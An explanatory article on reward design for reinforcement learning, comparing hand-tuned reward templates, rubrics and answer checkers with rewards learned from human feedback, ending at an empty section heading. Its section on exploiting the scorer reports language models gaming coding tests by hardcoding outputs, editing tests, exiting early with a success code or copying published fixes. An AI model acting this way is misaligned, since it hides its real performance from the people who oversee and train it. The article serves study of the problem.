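# Rewards learned from human feedback compared with hand-written reward templates

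## What a reward function does and three ways to obtain one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The rule that assigns the reward is the reward function. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and, since about 2019, the language models behind chatbots.

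In a board game the reward is easy to supply because the rules determine who wins. Most useful tasks have no such rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A robot has only its sensor readings, and nobody knows a formula that would identify a clean table from them. A designer can write an approximate formula and adjust it. Alternatively, people can judge examples of the robot's behaviour, and an algorithm can learn what they want from those judgements.

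### Policies, trajectories and returns

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step it observes the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. The policy starts close to random, and the temperature swings widely. After much trial and error, the thermostat may settle on a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

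A trajectory is one recorded run of behaviour: here, a sequence of temperatures and switchings. The return is the sum of the rewards along it,

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $r$ the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Because chance affects what happens, the training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the average over all the trajectories that the policy might produce.

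A reward function ranks policies. It doesn't specify how to achieve a high rank, and it gives no weight to anything its author left out. The thermostat's reward omits the electricity bill and wear on the switch, so a policy that turns the heater on and off every second scores the same as a steadier one that keeps the room equally warm.

### Why a language model's response can count as one action

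A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so one can treat each token as an action and the text so far as the situation in which the model takes it. Alternatively, one can treat the prompt as the situation and the entire response as a single action with a single reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes both approaches. The second is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, where one pull brings one payout.

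Treating a whole response as a single action loses little in ordinary chatbot training. Nothing unpredictable happens between tokens, because the next situation is the old text plus the new token. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so a response has no effect on which prompt comes next. The reward arrives only when the response is complete, which is the main argument for this description in *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024). *Back to Basics* tests the argument by comparing proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that works token by token, with a simpler one that samples several complete responses to a prompt and measures each one's reward against the average of the others. The simpler algorithm did better on every model and dataset tested. Under the single-action description, a trajectory is one response to one prompt, its return is its one reward, and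 discounting has no effect.

The description fits less well once the exchange has several turns. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) notes that in a live conversation the next situation depends on the user's reply. A single reward for a whole response is also a coarse signal, because it doesn't show which parts of the response were good. Kaufmann and colleagues note that in control tasks such as robot locomotion, a trajectory's return is usually assumed to be the sum of the rewards for its steps. That lets a learning algorithm work out which steps made the trajectory good.

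### The penalty for drifting from the reference policy

The thermostat started from nothing. A language model enters reinforcement learning already able to write fluent text and follow instructions, and careless training can destroy those abilities. Developers therefore keep a copy of the starting model, the reference policy, and penalise the policy in training for moving away from it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the quantity to maximise is

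$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives the response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability under the reference policy. Suppose training has made some response ten times as likely as it was. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the response must earn 2.3β more reward than before to be worth the move. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

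*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A high β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a low β lets it move further away to increase reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because a policy that maximises a learned reward without it starts to lose coherence. A likely reason is that the people who supplied the feedback mostly judged responses from the reference policy or something close to it, so the learned reward is well supported only for responses like those. But the penalty discourages good departures from the reference policy as well as bad ones. If the best response is one that the reference policy would almost never produce, the penalty makes the trained policy less likely to produce it too.

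KL divergence may not be the right measure. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that the usual penalty compares only the two policies' choices of action, although small differences in action can lead to very different situations over many steps. They propose comparing how often each policy visits each combination of situation and action. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large departures more heavily because it grows with the ratio of the probabilities instead of its logarithm. Penalising differences in visits gave better results by the true objective in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose regulation, and in language-model training. In some of these settings, a penalty on actions alone was hard to tune. When a language model's whole response is treated as one action, there are no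 later situations to visit, so their proposal changes only the divergence.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the measured reward while serving the intended goal worse. The measured reward is often called a proxy, and the goal behind it the true reward. Both designed and learned proxies can be hacked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items instead of following the track, under a reward set by the game's designers. It also cites a robot that placed itself between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp, which earned it undeserved reward from a function learned from people's judgements.

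Under one formal definition, a proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner, so it is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the two rewards never rank policies in opposite orders, provided the robot either cleans a room or does not.

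That safety disappears once policies may act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten does nearly twice as much good as one that only cleans the attic, but the proxy that omits the kitchen gives the first robot the lower score, 0.9 against 1. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that among all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant, the true reward is constant, or the two rank every policy in the same order.

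By that standard practically every usable reward is hackable, because a reversal anywhere counts, even among policies that training may never come near. Laidlaw and colleagues offer a test closer to practice. They start from a base policy, which for a language model would be the reference policy. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The two correlate under ordinary human driving, but a policy trained to maximise average speed made commutes longer than before. Unlike the older definition, this one also excludes a "proxy" that is the true reward with its sign reversed, which nobody would choose in good faith.

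### Three routes from a person's wishes to a policy

A designer can write a reward template by choosing the features, which are measurable quantities such as elapsed time, and deciding how they combine. Only numbers such as weights are then left to set. For language models, the template may be a program that checks whether an answer is correct, or a rubric, which is a weighted list of written criteria that another model uses to grade the response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists both, along with learned rewards, as the sources of reward in language-model training.

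Developers can also collect human feedback and fit a reward model to it, a separate network that outputs a reward. Christiano and colleagues did this because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person score all of it would be far too expensive. Their human raters compared short video clips covering less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the fitted network scored the rest. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that separating the reward model from the policy lets developers test the reward model by itself and keep training the policy on behaviour that no person has judged.

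One can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the feedback. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) is a prominent example for language models. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) does the same for control tasks, on the grounds that preference labels alone may not reveal the structure of the underlying reward. For a simulated hopping robot, a fitted model's predicted rewards matched the true ones poorly.

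The term "reward-model-free" can be confusing because it has two senses. It can mean "without a predefined form of reward", where nobody has fixed in advance which features count or how they combine. The system of Christiano and colleagues is reward-model-free in this sense, although a reward model is its central part. The term can also mean "without a separate reward model". *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this second sense, and trains a policy on stored comparisons without a reward network. A comparison with hand-written templates has to include both kinds of method, since both learn from feedback what a designer would otherwise have to specify.

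### A robot, a cup and a laptop

Suppose a household robot has to bring its owner a cup, and an open laptop is on the table between them. The robot can take three routes.

| Route | Time | Path of the cup |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 seconds | over the laptop |
| B | 6 seconds | around the laptop |
| C | 9 seconds | around the laptop |

The owner prefers B to both A and C, and less firmly prefers A to C. Each delivery is one trajectory, and the choice of route can count as a single action, as a language model's response can.

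Two features are enough to describe the routes, the time taken and whether the cup passes over the laptop, but the reward needs both. A reward for speed alone sends the robot along A, which is a small case of reward hacking because A gets the highest score even though the owner prefers B. A reward for avoiding the laptop alone gives B and C the same score. The owner will wait a little to keep the cup clear of the laptop, but would rather take the risk than wait as long as C requires.

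Tasks of this sort are common in robotics research. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) includes one in which a robot arm must avoid passing above a laptop and another in which it must carry a cup upright. But a person's feedback usually fits more than one explanation. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) consider someone who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The same movement takes the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person might have intended any of these effects. The owner's choice of B over A is similarly ambiguous, because the owner may be concerned for the laptop or may just dislike seeing a cup move fast.

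Each of the three ways to obtain a policy relies on assumptions about the owner, and the robot may behave badly when they are false. A template requires an owner, or a designer acting for the owner, who can say which features matter and roughly how much. If the laptop never occurs to them, the robot will carry cups over it. Methods that learn from comparisons require less self-knowledge, but they need a choice model, an assumed formula that links the owner's answers to the reward the owner has in mind. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one route to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the owner watches the three deliveries on video and picks whichever looks most careful, the choice reflects appearance instead of the reward the formula assumes, and the error carries over into whatever the robot learns.

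## Reward templates tuned by hand

### The linear template and the tuning cycle

The usual hand-written reward adds up a set of features, each multiplied by a weight:

$$r(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + w_2 f_2(s,a) + \dots + w_n f_n(s,a).$$

The designer chooses the features $f_i$ once and then adjusts the weights $w_i$. A positive weight rewards a feature and a negative weight punishes it. Without discounting, the return of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its feature totals, so one can compare two trajectories using those totals. Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that only the proportions between the weights matter, since multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged. A feature can be a nonlinear function of what the robot measures, such as the square of its speed, so the reward does not have to be linear in those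 measurements.

Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a simulated craft has to land between two flags, has a reward of this kind with eight features. Four measure changes from one moment to the next in the craft's distance to the pad, speed, tilt and number of legs touching the ground. The other four record use of the side engine, use of the main engine, a crash and a safe landing.

Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so the designer guesses, trains a policy, watches what it does and changes the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) says the field calls this "graduate student descent", after the gradient descent that trains neural networks. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous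 Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) asked teams that had published driving systems how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that answered had written a linear reward and then changed its weights or features until the policy drove acceptably.

### What hand tuning assumes

Hand tuning can succeed only if some setting of the feature weights ranks behaviour as the designer would. The designer must also be able to quantify trade-offs, such as how many seconds of waiting are as bad as one pass over a laptop. Finally, the tests must cover the situations that will arise in deployment, because a bad weight goes unnoticed unless it causes bad behaviour while someone is watching.

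The cup delivery shows what happens when a template's features can't express the owner's preferences. The owner ranks the 6-second route B first, the 4-second route A, which passes over the laptop, second, and the 9-second route C last. Suppose the template contains only time, with weight $w$, so that a delivery lasting $t$ seconds scores $wt$. Ranking B above A requires $6w > 4w$, so $w$ must be positive, which rewards slowness. Ranking B above C requires $6w > 9w$, so $w$ must be negative. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a designer who keeps tuning will see the robot switch between A and C and never take B.

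Now add a feature that equals 1 if the cup passes over the laptop. Let $c$ be the penalty per second and $p$ the penalty for the laptop. The routes score

$$A: -4c - p, \qquad B: -6c, \qquad C: -9c.$$

B beats C whenever $c$ is positive, and B beats A whenever $p > 2c$, so the robot takes B if the laptop penalty is more than twice the penalty per second. The owner's remaining preference, for A over C, requires $p < 5c$. A designer who only watches which route the robot takes will never discover this upper limit, because the robot takes B at both $p = 3c$ and $p = 50c$. But if a chair blocks route B, the robot with the larger penalty takes C, the nine-second detour that the owner likes least, instead of A.

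A template can also fit every stated preference with the wrong feature. Suppose the template penalises the gap between the delivery time and six seconds. The gaps are 2 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C, which reproduces the owner's whole ranking even though the template has no term for a laptop. On a bare table, a robot using this template would take six seconds over a delivery it could make in four.

### Missing features

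The list of features can get long. For driving, Knox and colleagues include progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A reward that covers progress but leaves out the passengers' experience is likely to produce hard acceleration and jolting, because neither lowers the reward.

Rewards that researchers use as benchmarks have the same gaps. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot scored well on the benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's arm, even though it at one point pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On a humanoid robot, a scripted policy that hopped backwards earned a reward for walking comparable to that of the trained policies, and one that rocked in place did the same for crawling. Only two people, both authors, rated how natural the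 trained policies looked, but hopping backwards is clearly not what the benchmark's designers meant by walking.

Shi and Knox propose a procedure for finding the features. The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters, until the answers reveal no deeper objective. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, and "drive smoothly" matters because it keeps passengers comfortable. The designer then needs a measurable stand-in for each basic objective, such as trip duration in seconds. Shi and Knox concede that a policy may game a stand-in, and suggest using several, chosen so that gaming all of them at once would require something close to the intended behaviour. This suggestion is in tension with a warning from Knox and colleagues about features that overlap. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both penalise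 damage to the car, so the designer unintentionally counts it twice. Asking why also helps only with objectives that someone has thought of.

### Wrong weights

A template can contain all the right features and still rank behaviour badly. Knox and colleagues tested published driving rewards on two hypothetical trips, one in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return, because the credit for the first half of the trip outweighed any penalty for the collision.

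Ranking that pair correctly is still a weak test of a reward. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway through a trip earns 5 for the distance covered but loses $P$. Any $P$ above 5 makes the crash worse than parking. But a policy that completes $N$ trips for every crash earns $10N + 5 - P$, which beats staying parked unless $P$ is at least $10N + 5$. With $P = 105$, driving still scores higher than parking even at one crash for every eleven completed trips. To rule out anything worse than one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty has to exceed 100,000 points, which few people would guess when a completed trip is worth 10.

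Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would have allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road standards don't apply. An objection to using a huge collision penalty is that it teaches an untrained policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a competent policy, or raise the penalty in stages until it reaches its true value. The objection does suggest that the weights were bad because designers tuned them until training went well, and a weight that helps an untrained policy learn may be far too lenient for a finished car.

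Many experienced people fail even on a toy problem. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experienced people an hour with a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The reward template has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger, and 0 otherwise, matches the task exactly.

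Of the rewards that participants submitted, 53% failed to encode the task, meaning the best policy under the reward did worse at staying fed in at least one arrangement of food and water. The main cause was scoring each state by how good it seemed, which 83% of participants did. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Rewards add up, so this scheme fails even though each number looks sensible by itself. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking can collect 0.3 at every step, as much as 60 over an episode, while walking to the food exposes it to thirst and its penalties. The best policy under this reward is therefore to keep drinking until the episode ends. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. Seven of the 30 participants were advanced undergraduates, but most of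 the others were doctoral students, the sort of people who write rewards for research.

### Shaping terms

A reward that states the task exactly is often hard to learn from. If the robot earns a point only when the cup arrives, an untrained policy may try for a very long time before it earns one. Designers therefore add shaping terms, which reward behaviour that seems to lead towards the goal. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of 19 driving papers, which rewarded keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Such rules are sound most of the time, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. One racing team reported that its cars missed the best line around the track because the reward held them to the middle. In Hungry Thirsty, 97% of the participants added shaping, although every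 available algorithm could learn the task without it.

Some shaping terms let a policy collect reward indefinitely without finishing the task. Suppose the robot earns a point for every centimetre the cup moves towards the owner and loses nothing when it moves back. The robot can earn 10 points each time it swings the cup 10 centimetres forward and back, but it would stop earning points once it delivered the cup. The racing-game boat that circled for bonus items exploited the same kind of loophole.

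Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be minus the distance from the cup to the owner. The shaping term for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the forward swing gains 10 points and the backward swing loses them again. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with matching discounts, so everything cancels except the two ends:

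$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets the potential of every final situation to zero, the only term left is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends just on where the robot started. From a given start, every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same, but the robot gets useful feedback at every step.

The guarantee covers only the shaping term. If the underlying reward omits the laptop, potential-based shaping will help the robot learn sooner to carry cups over it. Potential-based shaping also requires the designer to write the true reward and the shaping term separately. Knox and colleagues closely studied eight of the 13 shaped driving rewards, and none of the papers that introduced those eight made the separation explicit.

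### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Designers who tune a reward by trial and error judge it by how one algorithm performs with it, so they may also choose a reward that suits that algorithm instead of the task. This problem is harder to notice because the resulting policy works well.

Booth and colleagues measured the effect by training agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents fed themselves throughout training, then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here it was between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward's rank under one setting gave almost no information about its rank under another.

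They then compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that the human participants had written, and agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, both standard algorithms. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain statement of the task with no shaping.

The participants' own sessions showed the same pattern less clearly. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy arrangements, 15 had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is strict because it counts a shortfall against participants even on algorithms they may never have used. Still, the pattern implies that if a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then uses that reward to compare the algorithm with a rival's, the comparison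 favours the team's algorithm. The results all come from one grid world, so it is unknown how far they carry over to robots or cars.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Designers could catch some of these errors before training anything if they had a way to check the weights directly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced one, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the coefficient measures how well the reward's returns agree with those comparisons, using a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

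$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

The three cup routes make three pairs. A penalty on time alone orders two of them as the owner does and reverses the third, so the coefficient is 1/3. With a laptop penalty between $2c$ and $5c$, the coefficient is 1. Above $5c$ it drops to 1/3 again, because A and C swap places. A reward that sends the cup over the laptop can therefore get the same coefficient as one that correctly sends it around, because the coefficient treats all pairs alike, while the robot's behaviour depends mainly on which route ranks first.

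In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score helps people tune reward weights. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of Lunar Lander to match an expert's preferences. All could watch 15 pairs of clips that the expert had judged and see the return their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the alignment score, updated after every change. The experimenters then trained agents on each person's final weights and recorded how often the craft came down with at least one leg on the pad.

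| Group | Alignment score | Success rate | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without score | 0.68 | 0 | 8 |
| Without score | 0.61 | 0 | 21 |
| Without score | 0.24 | 0 | 79 |
| Without score | 0.41 | 0 | 54 |
| Without score | 0.64 | 0.992 | 86 |
| With score | 0.75 | 0.6 | 19 |
| With score | 0.62 | 1.0 | 5 |
| With score | 0.42 | 0 | 16 |
| With score | 0.73 | 0.168 | 55 |
| With score | 0.76 | 1.0 | 80 |
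| With score | 0.81 | 0.992 | 89 |

The average success rate was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it. People who had the score also reported about 30% less mental workload, but they made only slightly fewer adjustments, averaging 44 compared with 50.

Eleven participants are too few for a firm conclusion. One participant accounts for the entire 0.20, and a second success in that group would have doubled it. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement, and a two-sided test on the same results gives about 0.08. The score was also only loosely related to success. One participant reached 0.68 but never landed on the pad, while another reached 0.62 and always did.

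The participants' weights are more informative than the averages. Lunar Lander's default reward uses the same eight features and produced a success rate of 1.00, so the features were good enough and the failures came from the weights. Two people, one in each group, gave the distance feature a positive weight, which rewards the craft for moving away from the pad. Another participant gave it 20 points for crashing. One participant set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. That reward describes the goal correctly and had an alignment score of 0.73, but it offers so little guidance that agents succeeded only 17% of the time.

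The expert was one of the researchers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns that the coefficient can mislead a designer if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Because tuning by hand still took work, Muslimani and colleagues used a smoothed form of the coefficient, called Soft-TAC, to learn weights automatically from comparisons.

### Having a language model fill in the template

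*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, by Yu, Gileadi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), uses a language model to choose the weights and targets in a reward template. The reward is a weighted sum in which each term measures the gap between a quantity, such as the height of a robot's body, and its target.

The system, built on GPT-4, filled in the reward templates in two stages. To make a robot dog stand on its hind feet, for example, the model first completed a written form describing the motion, with entries such as the angle of the torso in degrees and the height of each foot. A second prompt then had the model turn the form into calls to functions that set the terms of the reward. These specified a torso height of 0.7 metres and an upward pitch of 90 degrees, with the front feet at 0.7 metres and the back feet on the ground. The system used the intermediate form because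 the model could describe motions well in words but often failed at complex tasks when it had to produce the reward in one step.

The system replanned the robot's movements at every step instead of training a policy, so the user saw the result immediately and could ask for changes, such as a moonwalk. It reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the language model wrote code that called a fixed set of ready-made skills.

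This removes much of the work of finding numbers, but people still have to choose the features. A language model may well have learned that people dislike cups above laptops, but it can't include that in the reward if the template has no term for it. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classes the system as one that depends on templates and on reward components people define by hand. Later systems, including the one in that paper, have the language model write the reward code.

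### Inverse reward design

Every method so far takes the finished reward literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should treat it as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer makes sure the reward works in the training situations they have in mind, so it is evidence of their wishes only in those situations. The robot therefore uses the written reward and the training environment to infer which objectives could have led someone to write that reward. In a new environment, it plans cautiously, taking all of those objectives into account.

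Suppose the designer of the cup robot tested it only on bare tables and wrote a penalty of $c$ per second. On a table with a laptop, a robot that follows this reward literally takes route A. But on bare tables the robot would have behaved the same whether the true laptop penalty was 0, $3c$ or $50c$, so the written reward is compatible with all three. Route A might then be worth $-4c$, $-7c$ or $-54c$, while B is worth $-6c$ in every case. A cautious robot accepts the extra two seconds and takes B. If the designer had tested with a laptop on the table and still penalised only time, the same formula would be evidence that the designer doesn't mind the robot taking A.

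Their experiments suggest that the approach can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking. The robot still needs some measurement that distinguishes passing over a laptop from passing over bare wood, because otherwise it has nothing to be uncertain about. A robot that reasons this way about every object missing from the tests will also be overly cautious, steering around newspapers and fruit bowls.

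Booth and colleagues read the Hungry Thirsty study as support for the central assumption of inverse reward design, that a designer's reward is right for the training cases. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. Many people had evidently written a reward that was right for some situations and wrong for others, as inverse reward design expects. The five rewards that failed even in the easier, adjacent arrangements are a problem for the assumption, because a robot relying on it would draw false conclusions from them.

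Two later projects changed the designer's task. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, and an algorithm combines them into a probability distribution over the true reward, so nobody has to find one set of weights that works in every environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the computer searches for environments where the current reward is likely to fail and shows them to the designer, who corrects the reward. This produced better rewards than testing on random environments or on those that looked most difficult. In one case, the self-driving car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other cars, which a designer choosing tests by difficulty would probably have skipped. However, the designer in these experiments was simulated and worked from a known true reward, so the experiments don't show how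 the method copes with a person who makes mistakes such as rewarding a lander for crashing.

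## Answer checkers and rubrics as reward templates for language models

### Exact answers and test suites

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the whole reward function can be a short program that finds the final answer in the model's response, compares it with the stored one, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the reward function runs the model's code on a test suite, a set of inputs paired with the outputs that correct code should give, and returns 1 if every test passes. Developers call both verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is about as simple as a reward template can be, with a single feature and no weights to tune.

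In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) credit verifiable rewards with strong gains in mathematics and coding. They also cite evidence that models can improve substantially under spurious rewards, so improvement during training is weak evidence that the reward was good.

An answer checker scores only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right number earns full reward. A test suite can cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list, and the suite contains three lists. A program that returns stored results for those three lists will pass, as will one that edits the tests, if the model has permission to edit them. In some set-ups the code can call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the run with the signal for success before any test can fail.

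### Exploiting the scorer

Several evaluations have measured how often finished models do this sort of thing. A model's weights stay fixed during an evaluation, so the results show how it already behaves, not what a given reward would teach it in training.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models on coding and non-coding tasks, some requiring a single response and others many steps with tools. Every model exploited flaws in the task specifications, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least often. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of exploitation, which suggests that training contributes to the behavior.

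Exploits are easiest to count when a coding problem has no legitimate solution, because any program that passes must have exploited the tests. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates on such problems of 37.5% for Mythos Preview and 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged hacking, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, the prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). These rates don't carry over directly to everyday work, where an honest solution usually exists.

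Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, audited runs on solvable problems from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the published fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

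If the 63% applies to the run that scored 87.1%, about 55 points of Opus's score came from retrieved fixes, yet blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus could evidently solve most of those problems without looking up the fix. The scorer gave copied fixes the same credit as original solutions, so a training reward built on it would reinforce both equally.

### Rubric rewards

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer to match and no tests to run. A rubric replaces the single check with weighted criteria written for the particular prompt. A second language model, the verifier, gives a yes or no on each criterion. Let $g_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_k$ be its weight. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

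$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

This is the same linear template, but its features are a language model's judgements instead of distances and speeds, and a response earns credit for avoiding anything with a negative weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user writes that their father has had chest pain for an hour and asks what to do. A short response says only to call an ambulance at once. A long response covers causes, hospital tests and recovery under neat headings, but never mentions an ambulance.

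| Criterion | Weight | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 5 | yes | no |
| Names three possible causes | 3 | no | yes |
| Explains which tests a hospital may run | 3 | no | yes |
| Gives advice on diet and exercise afterwards | 2 | no | yes |
| Uses clear headings | 2 | no | yes |
| Recommends waiting until morning | −5 | no | no |

The short response scores (5 + 5)/20 = 0.50 and the long one (3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 5)/20 = 0.75. The long response scores higher because four easy criteria, worth 10 points together, outweigh the one that might save the man's life. A response that met every criterion would score 1, so the rubric still ranks the ideal response first. But a model that can't reliably recognise an emergency will gain more from adding easy material than from trying to recognise one.

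Raising the weight of the ambulance criterion above 10 would reverse the order of these two responses. In general, a critical criterion has to weigh more than the combined weight of the other criteria that could make up for missing it. Designers of driving rewards have the same difficulty with the penalty for a crash. Medical rubrics in RubricHub, a dataset that several of these experiments use, average about 30 criteria.

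### What a rubric assumes

A rubric works only if its author can list in advance everything that matters. Adding up the scores on its criteria makes sense only if doing well on some compensates for failing others. The verifier must also apply each criterion as the author meant it.

Language models often write the rubrics, because a training set may need more than ten thousand of them. Some models work from the prompt alone, while others use reference responses or pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. One of its 16 criteria requires a brief, direct statement of the age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and at least two uses of each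 of two synonyms for the injury. A parent who asked this question would probably want one or two sentences.

### The Scale AI experiment

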